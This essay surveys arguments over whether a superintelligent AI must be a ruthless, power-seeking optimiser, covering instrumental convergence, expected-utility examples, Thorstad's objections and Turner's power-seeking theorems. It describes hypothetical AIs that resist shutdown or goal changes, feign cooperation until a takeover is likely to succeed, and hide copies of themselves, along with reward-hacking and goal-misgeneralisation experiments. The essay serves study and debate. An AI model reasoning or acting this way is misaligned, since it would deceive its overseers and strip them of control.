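# Must a superintelligent AI be a ruthless optimiser? The range of possible AI minds and goals

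## What does it mean to call an AI a ruthless optimiser, and what else could it be?

Since the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about what an AI far more intelligent than any human would try to do. One well-known answer is that it would gather resources and power at humanity's expense, almost regardless of its original goal. This answer assumes that the AI is a ruthless optimiser, meaning that it works out which actions best serve its objective and takes them, however much they harm others. Critics have disputed nearly every part of this picture. Some doubt that a very capable AI needs goals at all, while others accept that it would have goals but doubt that these would bring it into conflict with humans.

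A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual field. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in their survey *Artificial Intelligence* that the argument that superintelligence is dangerous requires only a system that is very good at tasks that bring power, such as making money on the stock market or developing weapons. The word "superintelligence" suggests a single quantity, like an enormous IQ, and they think "supercapability" would be a better name. A system like this need not be conscious or have beliefs and desires like a human's. Saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it steers towards that outcome, not that it has feelings.

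### Goals, utility and ruthlessness

AI researchers use the word "agent" for any program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and decides how to act on it. An agent's final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help with a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, gives the example of tax returns, which almost everyone fills out only to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they really care about. An AI's final goals could be much stranger than a human's. Bostrom imagines one AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another whose final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips.

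An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest by some objective. A chess program that compares thousands of moves and plays the best-scoring one is an optimiser within the small world of the board. For the general case theorists have a standard model, the agent that maximises expected utility. The utility function supplies the objective. It assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, and, as Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, explains, the number is higher the better that outcome satisfies the agent's desires. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what its action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

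EU(action) = sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest total.

Gallow mentions an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its utility is 60 minus the delivery time in minutes. The road always takes 20 minutes, so its expected utility is 40. A short cut across a neighbour's vegetable patch takes 10 minutes nine times in ten, for a utility of 50, but one time in ten the delivery robot gets stuck in the mud and takes 40 minutes, for a utility of 20. The expected utility of the short cut is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47, which is higher than 40, so the AI sends the robot across the vegetable patch.

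Nothing in that sum refers to the neighbour, and that is enough to make the robot ruthless. An agent is ruthless if it is willing to harm others whenever that serves its objective, because their welfare has no weight in it. A malicious robot would have a different utility function, one that gave extra points for every ruined cabbage, and it would make detours to find more cabbages to ruin. Gallow quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who did much to shape this debate, as saying that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but has other uses for your atoms.

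Suppose the designers now subtract 10 points for a flattened vegetable patch. The short cut's score drops to 37, so the robot takes the road. If they subtract only 3, the short cut still scores 44 and the robot still flattens the vegetables. So a little concern for others does not guarantee different behaviour. How much is enough depends on how much the agent stands to gain by doing harm. Most people have enough for ordinary situations. For example, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) remarks that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

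Ruthless agents can also be fairly harmless. The milk robot has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind because, as Gallow notes, that would only delay the milk. An indifferent agent is dangerous only if it is able to harm people and doing so would better serve its objective.

### The two theses behind the argument

Some people expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people partly because of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual form. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is narrower than wisdom and, according to some of his critics, too narrow. He allows for small exceptions. Very complex goals may not fit into a very simple system, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent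 for long.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals such as survival and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. Before Bostrom's paper, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect their utility functions from modification, and would also tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it, and he concludes that an AI with harmless goals may still do harm. Bostrom credits him with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger, and people can pursue an instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

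### The space of possible minds

Both theses are about AI systems in general, most of which nobody has built. To think about them, writers picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds fill only a small part. This picture is older than the worry about superintelligence. The philosopher Aaron Sloman introduced it in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) for a kind of natural history. Mind Matters (2022), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, reprints a passage in which he expects the space to have "not two but many extremes" and calls it fruitless to divide the world into things that have the essence of mind and things that lack it. He thought it better to compare systems in detail and see where they resemble each other and where they differ. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later took a more mathematical approach. *The Universe of Minds*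 (Yampolskiy, 2014) equates minds with software and argues on that basis that there are infinitely many.

Yudkowsky uses the picture to warn against assuming that AIs will resemble us. All humans fit into a tiny dot in what he calls the design space of minds-in-general, and we have met nothing from most of the rest. He concludes that "AIs" do not form a natural class as humans do, and that asking what they will be like is a trick question. In a phrase Gallow quotes, the size of the space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". Even if we count only minds whose complete design fits into a trillion bits, there are roughly two to the power of a trillion of them. Each is a possible counterexample to the claim that all of them do something, and a possible example for the claim that at least one does.

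Yudkowsky's warning applies equally to someone who is sure that every superintelligence would be kind and someone who is sure that every one would be ruthless. But the large number of possible minds doesn't rule out a claim about all of them. There are infinitely many even numbers, and every one is divisible by two. Similarly, if some regularity holds for agents because of what it is to pursue a goal, it holds however many agents are possible. We also can't use the number of possible designs to work out which ones people are likely to build, because engineers don't choose designs at random.

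Bostrom relies on the picture of a wide space of possible minds to make room for orthogonality. He points out that Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, have nearly identical brains and are close neighbours in this space, though they seem to us about as different as two people can be. Even an intelligent alien would probably be closer to them than an AI need be. Because the alien would have evolved, we could reasonably guess that it cared about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake.

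Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, applies Sloman's phrase to a different problem, consciousness. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) asks how consciousness is distributed through the space and leans towards the view that human-level intelligence does not require it. His map has two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, and a brick sits in the corner where both are lowest. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) places nothing in the region for beings with a high capacity for consciousness and almost no likeness to humans, which he calls the void of inscrutability.

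Shanahan's reason comes from Wittgenstein. Words such as "conscious" get their meaning from what people can observe and share, so we couldn't meaningfully apply them to a being whose behaviour stayed completely unintelligible to us. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) therefore asks whether we could arrange an encounter with the being in a world we both inhabit, as a diver does with an octopus, instead of asking whether it is conscious. He places today's chatbots, which use very human language but are very strange in most other respects, at the edge of the void. He acknowledges that the diagram is philosophically problematic and serves a rhetorical purpose.

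Shanahan's two axes measure how human-like a mind is and how plausibly it is conscious, but not what it pursues. A system's position on his map therefore doesn't show whether it is ruthless. To judge that, we need the graph Bostrom imagines, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other.

### What "must" could mean

People who ask whether a superintelligent AI *must* be a ruthless optimiser may be asking whether it could be one, whether it probably would be one, or whether it would have to be one. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

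One coherent design is enough to show that a ruthless superintelligence is possible. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such a design exists, and the usual example is the paperclip maximiser. But Bostrom himself cautions that the thesis is only about logical possibility, and leaves open how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

Whether current methods of building AI are likely to produce such a machine is an engineering question, which we can't answer by surveying all possible minds. Bales and colleagues relay the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's observation that human intentions, the limits of the technology, and the materials and procedures of training will all constrain the goals that future systems develop. The question is then whether power would help with those goals, which may not resemble goals in general. Gallow likewise thinks it a fair concern that an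 AI trained for some task is more likely to end up wanting to perform that task than wanting something drawn at random from all possible desires. These constraints don't prove that AI will be safe, because training can also go wrong and leave a system with goals that nobody intended. Most of the serious disagreement is about how likely the dangerous outcomes are. Bostrom's statement in a later book that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is a claim about this likelihood.

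The necessity claim is that every way of building a superintelligence would produce a ruthless optimiser. Orthogonality counts against this claim, because if nearly any final goal can be combined with great intelligence, then so can the goal of seeing humans flourish. Instrumental convergence does not establish the claim either, since an agent devoted to human welfare might well want resources but would still have a reason not to harm people to get them. Anyone who thinks ruthlessness is unavoidable needs a further argument, for instance that competition would eliminate every gentler design.

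### Three claims about power

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates a claim about what would be useful with a claim about what agents would do. Thorstad separates them and adds a third, stronger claim. He states all three in terms of "several values"; here they are for power, which broadly means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

- *Goal Realization*: power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations.
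- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

Money illustrates the difference between them. It would help most people get most of what they want, and most people pursue some of it, but few would rob a bank for it. Almost nobody seeks permanent control over all of humanity, partly because they'd expect to fail and partly, Thorstad adds, because most people find the prospect unappealing.

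Even Catastrophic Goal Pursuit makes a claim about a wide range of agents. That claim applies to the systems companies build only if those systems fall within that range.

### What else it could be

A superintelligence might not want anything. Most useful technology has desires only in a metaphorical sense, and Gallow notes that it is natural to ask why smart technology should be any different. A superintelligence without wants could still answer questions or direct air traffic, but it would not pursue goals of its own.

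A superintelligent AI might instead have wants that do not compete with ours. These could be as alien as wanting to count sand, as long as the AI could satisfy them without taking the land, energy and matter that humans depend on.

Even if the AI did control those things, it might still tolerate humans or help them, either because its objective gives some weight to their welfare or because getting along with them is easier than getting rid of them. But as with the vegetable patch, some weight may not be enough to protect them when the gains from harm are large.

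Or an AI's values might improve with its intelligence, so that a mind able to outthink every human would also understand why it should not pursue its goals at their expense. That would require the orthogonality thesis to be false, or at least to fail for minds that reflect on their own goals.

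## Why would almost any goal give an AI reason to seek resources?

The case for instrumental convergence began as an informal argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent AI has a final goal about how the world turns out, and it takes whatever actions best achieve that goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, the AI will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, thinks better and controls more energy and matter.
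3. So it has a reason to secure all of these, even if it values none of them for their own sake.
4. Humans use much of the energy and matter within reach, and they could switch the AI off.
5. So if the AI is able to overpower humans, and its goal gives their welfare no weight, it will do so.

Defenders of the argument have mostly tried to show that survival, resources and the rest would be useful. Critics largely accept this, but ask why an agent must pursue everything it would find useful.

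### What would help with almost any goal

Omohundro opened his 2008 paper with a chess-playing robot that he thought would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. He explains why in more detail in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot's utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. It can't win while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it expects an engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to kill that engineer, and its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

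Bostrom lists self-preservation as one of five convergent instrumental values. His reason, a more general version of Omohundro's, is that an agent can usually do something to further its goal in the future if it still exists then. The goal has to concern the future, at least in part, but the agent doesn't have to fear death or value survival for its own sake.

An agent also has a reason to keep its present goal. If someone changed the chess robot's utility function so that it played checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its present standards. Bostrom considers keeping the same goal more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as the others keep that goal.

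Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others check that it had done so, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference transcript, describes an agent that deters attackers by making itself want revenge even when it leaves the agent worse off. Omohundro also thinks that an agent losing a war would accept changes to part of its utility function if the alternative was complete destruction.

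Better thinking helps with most goals because it leads to better decisions. The chess robot would need to discover a faster search algorithm only once to benefit in every later game, so it should look for improvements early. Omohundro doubts that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. If they gave the robot an aversion to editing its own code, it might build a second machine to do the improved calculations.

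Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how far self-improvement would go. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove every irrationality, except those that would take too many resources to remove, until it behaves like an ideal maximiser of expected utility. His example of irrationality is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving in circles without ending up better off. Bostrom sees no general reason to fix every inconsistency. A gambler with incoherent beliefs loses money only if he meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and clear thinking takes time and energy. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects a very strong interest in self-improvement in one special case, where an agent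 has a fairly unbounded goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy, though developing it and learning to use it takes time and resources. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without serious rivals would still have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft.

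Seeking resources is the item on Bostrom's list most likely to bring an AI into conflict with people. More processors could help the chess robot play better, as could money for chess books and tutors, so Omohundro concludes that the robot has reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Bostrom argues that an AI would have reason to seek more than the hardware it needs to run, even if it lacked the desire for comfort or status that often makes people want money beyond their basic needs. With mature technology, it could turn almost any matter and energy into something that served its goal, such as faster computers, backup systems or defences. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to plan better and to protect the planet. Obtaining this material would also take little initial effort, because a single successful self-replicating probe could start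 colonising a large part of the observable universe.

Bostrom adds that impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of anything that happens t years from now by d^t, where d is a little less than 1. A probe launched in year t costs c and brings in resources worth g, both valued at the time of launch. Seen from today, the launch is worth

d^t × (g − c)

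This shrinks as t grows, but stays positive as long as g is greater than c. If g and c don't change, a launch that is worthwhile now will still be worthwhile in a hundred million years. For a very impatient agent, like the milk robot, g may be smaller than c from the start, because g already includes a discount for the time the probe spends in flight.

### The AI that wants digits of pi

Bostrom applies this reasoning to an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Pi has infinitely many, so the AI can never finish. More processors would let it calculate digits faster, and it would need materials to build them and electricity to run them.

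An AI that seeks resources has two reasons to take an interest in humans. They might switch it off or change its goal, which makes them a threat. They also occupy land that could hold computers, use electricity that could power those computers, and are made of usable matter. Bostrom writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

While humans run the power stations, the AI may get more digits by working with them than by attacking. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation would get it 10 trillion digits, a successful takeover 10,000 trillion and a failed one none. Attempting a takeover would then have a higher expected yield than cooperating if the chance of success was above one in a thousand.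 Even then, the AI might wait until its chance was, say, nine in ten, because the expected yield would be far higher, and it would look cooperative in the meantime.

The takeover looks attractive partly because the goal is unbounded. If the AI's utility stopped rising at 10 trillion digits, controlling the world could give it nothing more than greater certainty of reaching that number. (Bostrom thinks that even the pursuit of certainty could use up unlimited resources, if the agent had nothing better to do with them.)

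The example also assumes that the agent can gather and use resources easily. Bostrom acknowledges that otherwise the agent may not find it worthwhile to seek more. An agent that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach, and he says we don't fully understand how several superintelligences would deal with one another.

Finally, the AI has no competing values. Suppose it also cared about human self-government, and considered the loss of it as bad as losing 20,000 trillion digits. A successful takeover would then score 10,000 − 20,000 = −10,000, and the AI would keep cooperating even if it were certain to win.

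### Harm without malice

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its best-known current form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Instrumental Convergence* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), they compare AIs to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. The AI they imagine cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things" rather than one simple goal such as calculating pi, and happy, free humans are not the best way to get any of those things.

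On this account, the harm comes from indifference. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise rivals more than Bostrom did. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might take a share of the universe's resources or destroy the first AI. The first AI couldn't control when this happened, so it might have to act before it was fully ready. Until it acted, it would have reason to hide what it was doing. They suggest it might store copies of itself where nobody would look, and hire people for small tasks that arouse no suspicion, until it had factories of its own. It would also prefer a plan that took a week to one that took a century, because a shorter plan leaves less time for something to go wrong.

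The assumption of an unbounded goal is easier to accept if the AI has many goals, because one insatiable preference among thousands is enough to make more resources useful. But more preferences also mean more chances that one of them concerns people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about humans, which is why they say "almost any goal", but they don't expect it to. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the supplement, gives two of their main replies to more hopeful writers: humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. The efficiency claim would not be enough alone, since people keep many things they care about, such as old dogs, without asking whether something else would do the job better.

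Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that nobody can soon build an AI smarter than humans without giving it the ability to develop and pursue long-term goals. A reviewer of their book in the magazine The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*) thinks they barely argue for this premise. If it is wrong, a superintelligence might exist to which their whole argument doesn't apply.

### From useful to pursued

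Omohundro's chess robot would rob a bank to pay for its chess, but concern for other people keeps Thorstad from robbing one. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail. Even an agent with no concern for anyone else could decide not to seek wealth for these reasons.

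His point is easy to put in symbols. Let B be what an agent would gain from having some resource, p its chance of getting it, C the cost of trying, and A the value of the best alternative. It is rational to pursue the resource only if

p × B − C > A

If the resource would be useful, B is greater than zero, but whether the agent will pursue it also depends on the other three quantities.

Gallow thinks that people blur this distinction when they say an AI "will be incentivised" to get resources, because the phrase can mean either that the AI would benefit from having them or that it would be rational to seek them. The claim about benefit is trivial under some definitions of power, such as the ability to achieve your ends at no cost. Power in this sense is useful, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing, and nobody predicts an AI takeover from the usefulness of candles. An AI could also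 have this kind of power without making humanity worse off.

Defenders of the argument reply that seeking resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us. Becoming a billionaire would take most people a lifetime, if they managed it at all, but a superintelligence might do it quickly and with little risk. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. People who accept the orthogonality thesis should be wary of making such assumptions without empirical evidence. An AI that hated disturbing its surroundings would see a large downside to strip mining, however good it was at mining.

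Gallow's answer works for only some of the drawbacks of seeking resources. Any project uses up time and material, and for the pi AI we can measure this loss in digits. Suppose it stops calculating for a day to build a machine that doubles its speed. By the end of the next day it has caught up, and from then on it is ahead. A more capable AI might build the machine in an hour. Greater ability therefore reduces this kind of loss for any goal that more resources would serve. But the AI may dislike other things about the project, and the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to expect either many such dislikes or none.

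Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technology and progress, makes a more practical objection. He agrees that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, but denies that every plan for fetching coffee must include personal security measures. He thinks a harmless goal could become dangerous only under extreme pressure to optimise, which companies have no economic reason to apply. He argues that their customers want AI that understands return on investment, and such an AI would not use up a star to make an outcome very slightly more certain.

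This is a good reason not to build such an AI on purpose. But once the AI is running, it may itself push for more resources. If training accidentally gave it a goal it could always advance with a little more effort, using the star could be worthwhile by its own standards.

### How misaligned would the AI have to be?

Whether an AI would disempower humanity thus depends on what else it values and how much. Many defenders of the argument expect AI values to be wrong in some way, and infer that AIs will seek power. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents, and that such agents would probably seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Together, these premises imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

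Thorstad objects that "misaligned" covers both small mistakes and enormous ones. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and he wouldn't be surprised if future systems had flaws like that. But such a flaw would give an AI little reason to seek world domination. The argument works only if AI values are much further off than this, and he describes two ways they could be.

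- *Catastrophic underweighting*: the agent gives some kinds of human disempowerment much less negative value than it should.
- *Rapid swamping*: the agent values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

The chess robot is an extreme case of underweighting, because it gives human disempowerment no negative value at all.

Developers might build an AI with values like these by accident, because they can't write down exactly what they want and so reward the system for something that only resembles it. Thorstad cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. He also quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer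 as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to every living human, because this is the fastest way to test its drugs.

A system may also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In an experiment Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys. When researchers put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may fail to notice such mistakes, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and a system with bad goals could have reason to hide them.

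Thorstad accepts that mistakes will happen and some will go undetected, but he sees little reason to think they will be large enough. The agent with the keys was very simple, whereas a language model learns from text about nearly everything humans know and can easily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons.

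This conversation shows that the model could recognise an atrocity when someone described one to it, which is real progress over an agent with a bucket on its head. But a system may know that humans would object to a plan and still give their objection little weight, and an answer in a chat is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when acting for itself. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal involves an error nearly as large as the argument needs.

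Defenders of the argument can reply that a small error in an AI's goals may grow when a powerful AI optimises hard for it. Whether the error quickly outweighs the AI's other values depends on how much of the overvalued thing it can get, and a more capable AI can get more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI gives human self-government 1,000 points. It also gives 1 point to every extra million cups of green tea that people drink in a day, where its designers wanted it to give none. At first it can only run advertisements, which add 50 million cups a day and earn 50 points, too few for it to give up self-government. But if it later became able to take over the world, it could make eight billion people drink ten extra cups a day each. That is 80 billion cups, or 80,000 points, far more than the 1,000 it gives self-government. It would keep humans alive to drink the tea, but they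 would no longer be in charge.

The AI's values haven't changed, but an error that looked trivial when the AI could only advertise is now a case of rapid swamping. Developers therefore can't judge how dangerous a flaw is from a weaker system's behaviour alone. Likewise, in Russell's cancer example, "as quickly as possible" is a harmless instruction to a laboratory assistant, who has no means of giving everyone tumours.

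Not every error would grow like this. If the AI's interest in tea levelled off at 500 points, no quantity of tea could outweigh self-government. Nor could it if the AI refused to overrule people however many points it stood to gain. So defenders of the argument need to show that training is likely to leave an AI with a mistaken desire, though not necessarily a monstrous one, that becomes more important as the AI's abilities grow, and with no firm limit on what it will do to satisfy that desire. The experiments with tomatoes and keys are too small to settle whether this is likely.

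## Do the mathematical theorems show that AI agents will seek power?

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal argument for instrumental convergence into mathematics. They usually assume we don't know the AI's goal, describe a choice it faces, and work out which option would best serve most possible goals. If the option that gives the AI more power would best serve most goals, that looks like a reason to expect AIs to seek power.

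Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two doors. Behind one is a switch that turns it off for good, which leads to a single outcome. Behind the other is a room where it can paint the wall red, green or blue, which makes three more outcomes. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we give each outcome a random utility, drawn independently from the same range. The agent then goes through the door that leads to the outcome with the highest utility. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the highest, and three of them are in the room, so the agent chooses the room with probability 3/4. It favours the room because more of the outcomes are there, not because it fears the switch.

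### A formula for power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets out the model on which most later theorems build. The model is a Markov decision process, which is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent collects as a reward whenever it visits that state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 fixes how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.5, a reward counts half as much if it comes one step later. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

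The two doors fit this model. From the corridor, one action takes the agent to an "off" state that it can never leave. The other takes it to the entrance of the room, from which it can move to red, green or blue and stay there.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their formula is

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The agent's current state is s, and D is a probability distribution over reward functions. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R would collect by following an optimal policy from s. E is the average over all the reward functions in D, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total over all future steps into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without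 limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose D gives each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. In the off state the agent gets the same reward forever, and this reward is 1/2 on average, so its POWER there is 1/2. At the entrance of the room it can go to the best of three states. The highest of the three rewards is 3/4 on average, so its POWER there is 3/4.

### What "most" goals means

These figures depend on D. If D contained only reward functions that reward being off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for claims that hold whichever distribution we start with, which they find by counting permutations. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same numbers but changes which states get them.

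If we ignore the corridor and the entrance, a reward function might give 3 to off, 2 to red, 1 to green and 0 to blue. These four numbers can be arranged over the four states in 24 ways. Off has the highest number in 6 of them, and one of the colours has it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, which the room wins by 18 to 6. When they say that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that it wins or ties such a vote, whichever reward function we begin with.

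The agent prefers the room in more arrangements than it prefers off. If off has the highest number, swapping the numbers for off and red gives red the highest number, so the agent prefers the room. Each arrangement in which the agent prefers off can therefore be paired with a different one in which it prefers the room. The arrangements in which blue has the highest number are left over, because swapping off and red doesn't change the agent's choice, and in these it also prefers the room.

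Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to larger environments by tracking which states each policy would visit, and how often. One state offers at least as many options as another if, after we swap some of the labels, it allows every pattern of visits that the other allows. They prove two main results.

- *States with more options have more power.* If state s contains a relabelled copy of everything available from state t, then s has at least as much POWER as t for most distributions over reward functions.
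- *Preserving options tends to be optimal.* Suppose action a leads to a region that contains a relabelled copy of the region action b leads to, and the agent can't enter either region in any other way. Then a is at least as likely as b to be optimal, again for most distributions.

Both results hold at any discount rate γ, partly because they allow ties. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the off state with the entrance to the room and has no general reason to favour either.

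Few environments are symmetrical enough for these two results. Turner and colleagues proved another for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. For most reward functions, such an agent won't end up in any one particular state if it could settle in several others instead. Many models represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so under most reward functions the agent does best to avoid it. Their example is Pac-Man with the usual rules but arbitrary rewards instead of the score. If a ghost catches Pac-Man on the next move, the screen freezes for good, but if he escapes he can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes, one of which is probably better.

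The same mathematics also favours some harmless behaviour. A robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

### How far the theorems reach

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care a lot about the future would take resources from others. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. Their model also assumes that agents know exactly what state they are in and always find an optimal policy, whereas real systems usually see only part of their surroundings and are rarely optimal. Even within the model, gaining POWER would be a detour for most reward functions in some environments.

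Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had approached resources more directly in 2016. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Tarsney (2025), describes their model as a world of separate regions in which the agent decides how to allocate resources among the regions. Fixed rules determine how the resources it uses at one step produce new ones at the next. Their theorem therefore covers resource acquisition, but only by assuming a good deal about how resources work.

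*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. The agent need only be retargetable, which roughly means that someone could redirect its choices by changing a parameter, such as which outcome has which utility. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets confused one time in five and tosses a coin to pick a door. It still chooses the room with probability 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.7.

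Turner later became much more critical of this work. He concluded that he had been wrong to focus on optimal policies, and that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the AI's goal. Rewards shape a system during training, but the resulting system needn't want reward or act to maximise it. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for agents that plan with their own utility function. The theorems don't establish whether training produces such agents.

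### Dreamland

The room beats the switch because it contains more outcomes. Thorstad uses this fact against the theorems by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a place where the agent can move freely between many states but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

Suppose we replace the switch in the corridor with a Dreamland that has twelve outcomes, one for each breed of sheep the agent might count. There are now fifteen outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it enters Dreamland with probability 12/15, or 80 per cent. With 300 breeds, the probability would be 99 per cent.

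People who rely on the theorems could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers could easily remove the danger by teaching their AIs about Dreamland. Alternatively, people who rely on the theorems could answer that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all twelve kinds of sheep-counting about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer. The twelve outcomes would then count as one, and the agent would again choose the room with probability 3/4. But if we may merge outcomes in Dreamland, we may also merge them in the room. If the agent doesn't care about the colour of the wall, each option offers only one kind of outcome, and the agent chooses the room only half the time. The probability depends on which differences the agent cares about, which we can't find out by counting outcomes.

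A defender could reply that the real world is much larger than a room with three colours. An agent in the outside world could count every sheep it might count in Dreamland and also rearrange the continents, so the outside world contains a copy of Dreamland's outcomes and many others. This answers the version of the objection in which Dreamland has more outcomes. But an agent that wanted only to count sheep would care about the continents only if they helped it count, so we would still need to know something about its goal.

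### Shutdown and shuffled values

Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns whether agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent could resist shutdown without seeking that much power, for example if it only wanted to paint a wall. Resistance to shutdown matters later in the argument, where it explains why people might be unable to stop an AI that had already set out to disempower them.

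Thorstad considers two ways to close this gap and objects to both. The first is that agents would seize as many resources as they could to keep their options open. Thorstad replies that getting rid of humans might also close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with, and that an agent can value its options without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them. The second is that seeking POWER is dangerous in itself. But POWER in Turner's sense is only the ability to achieve various goals, and an agent might want it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues offered the claim about resources only as a conjecture, so their position on it is close to Thorstad's.

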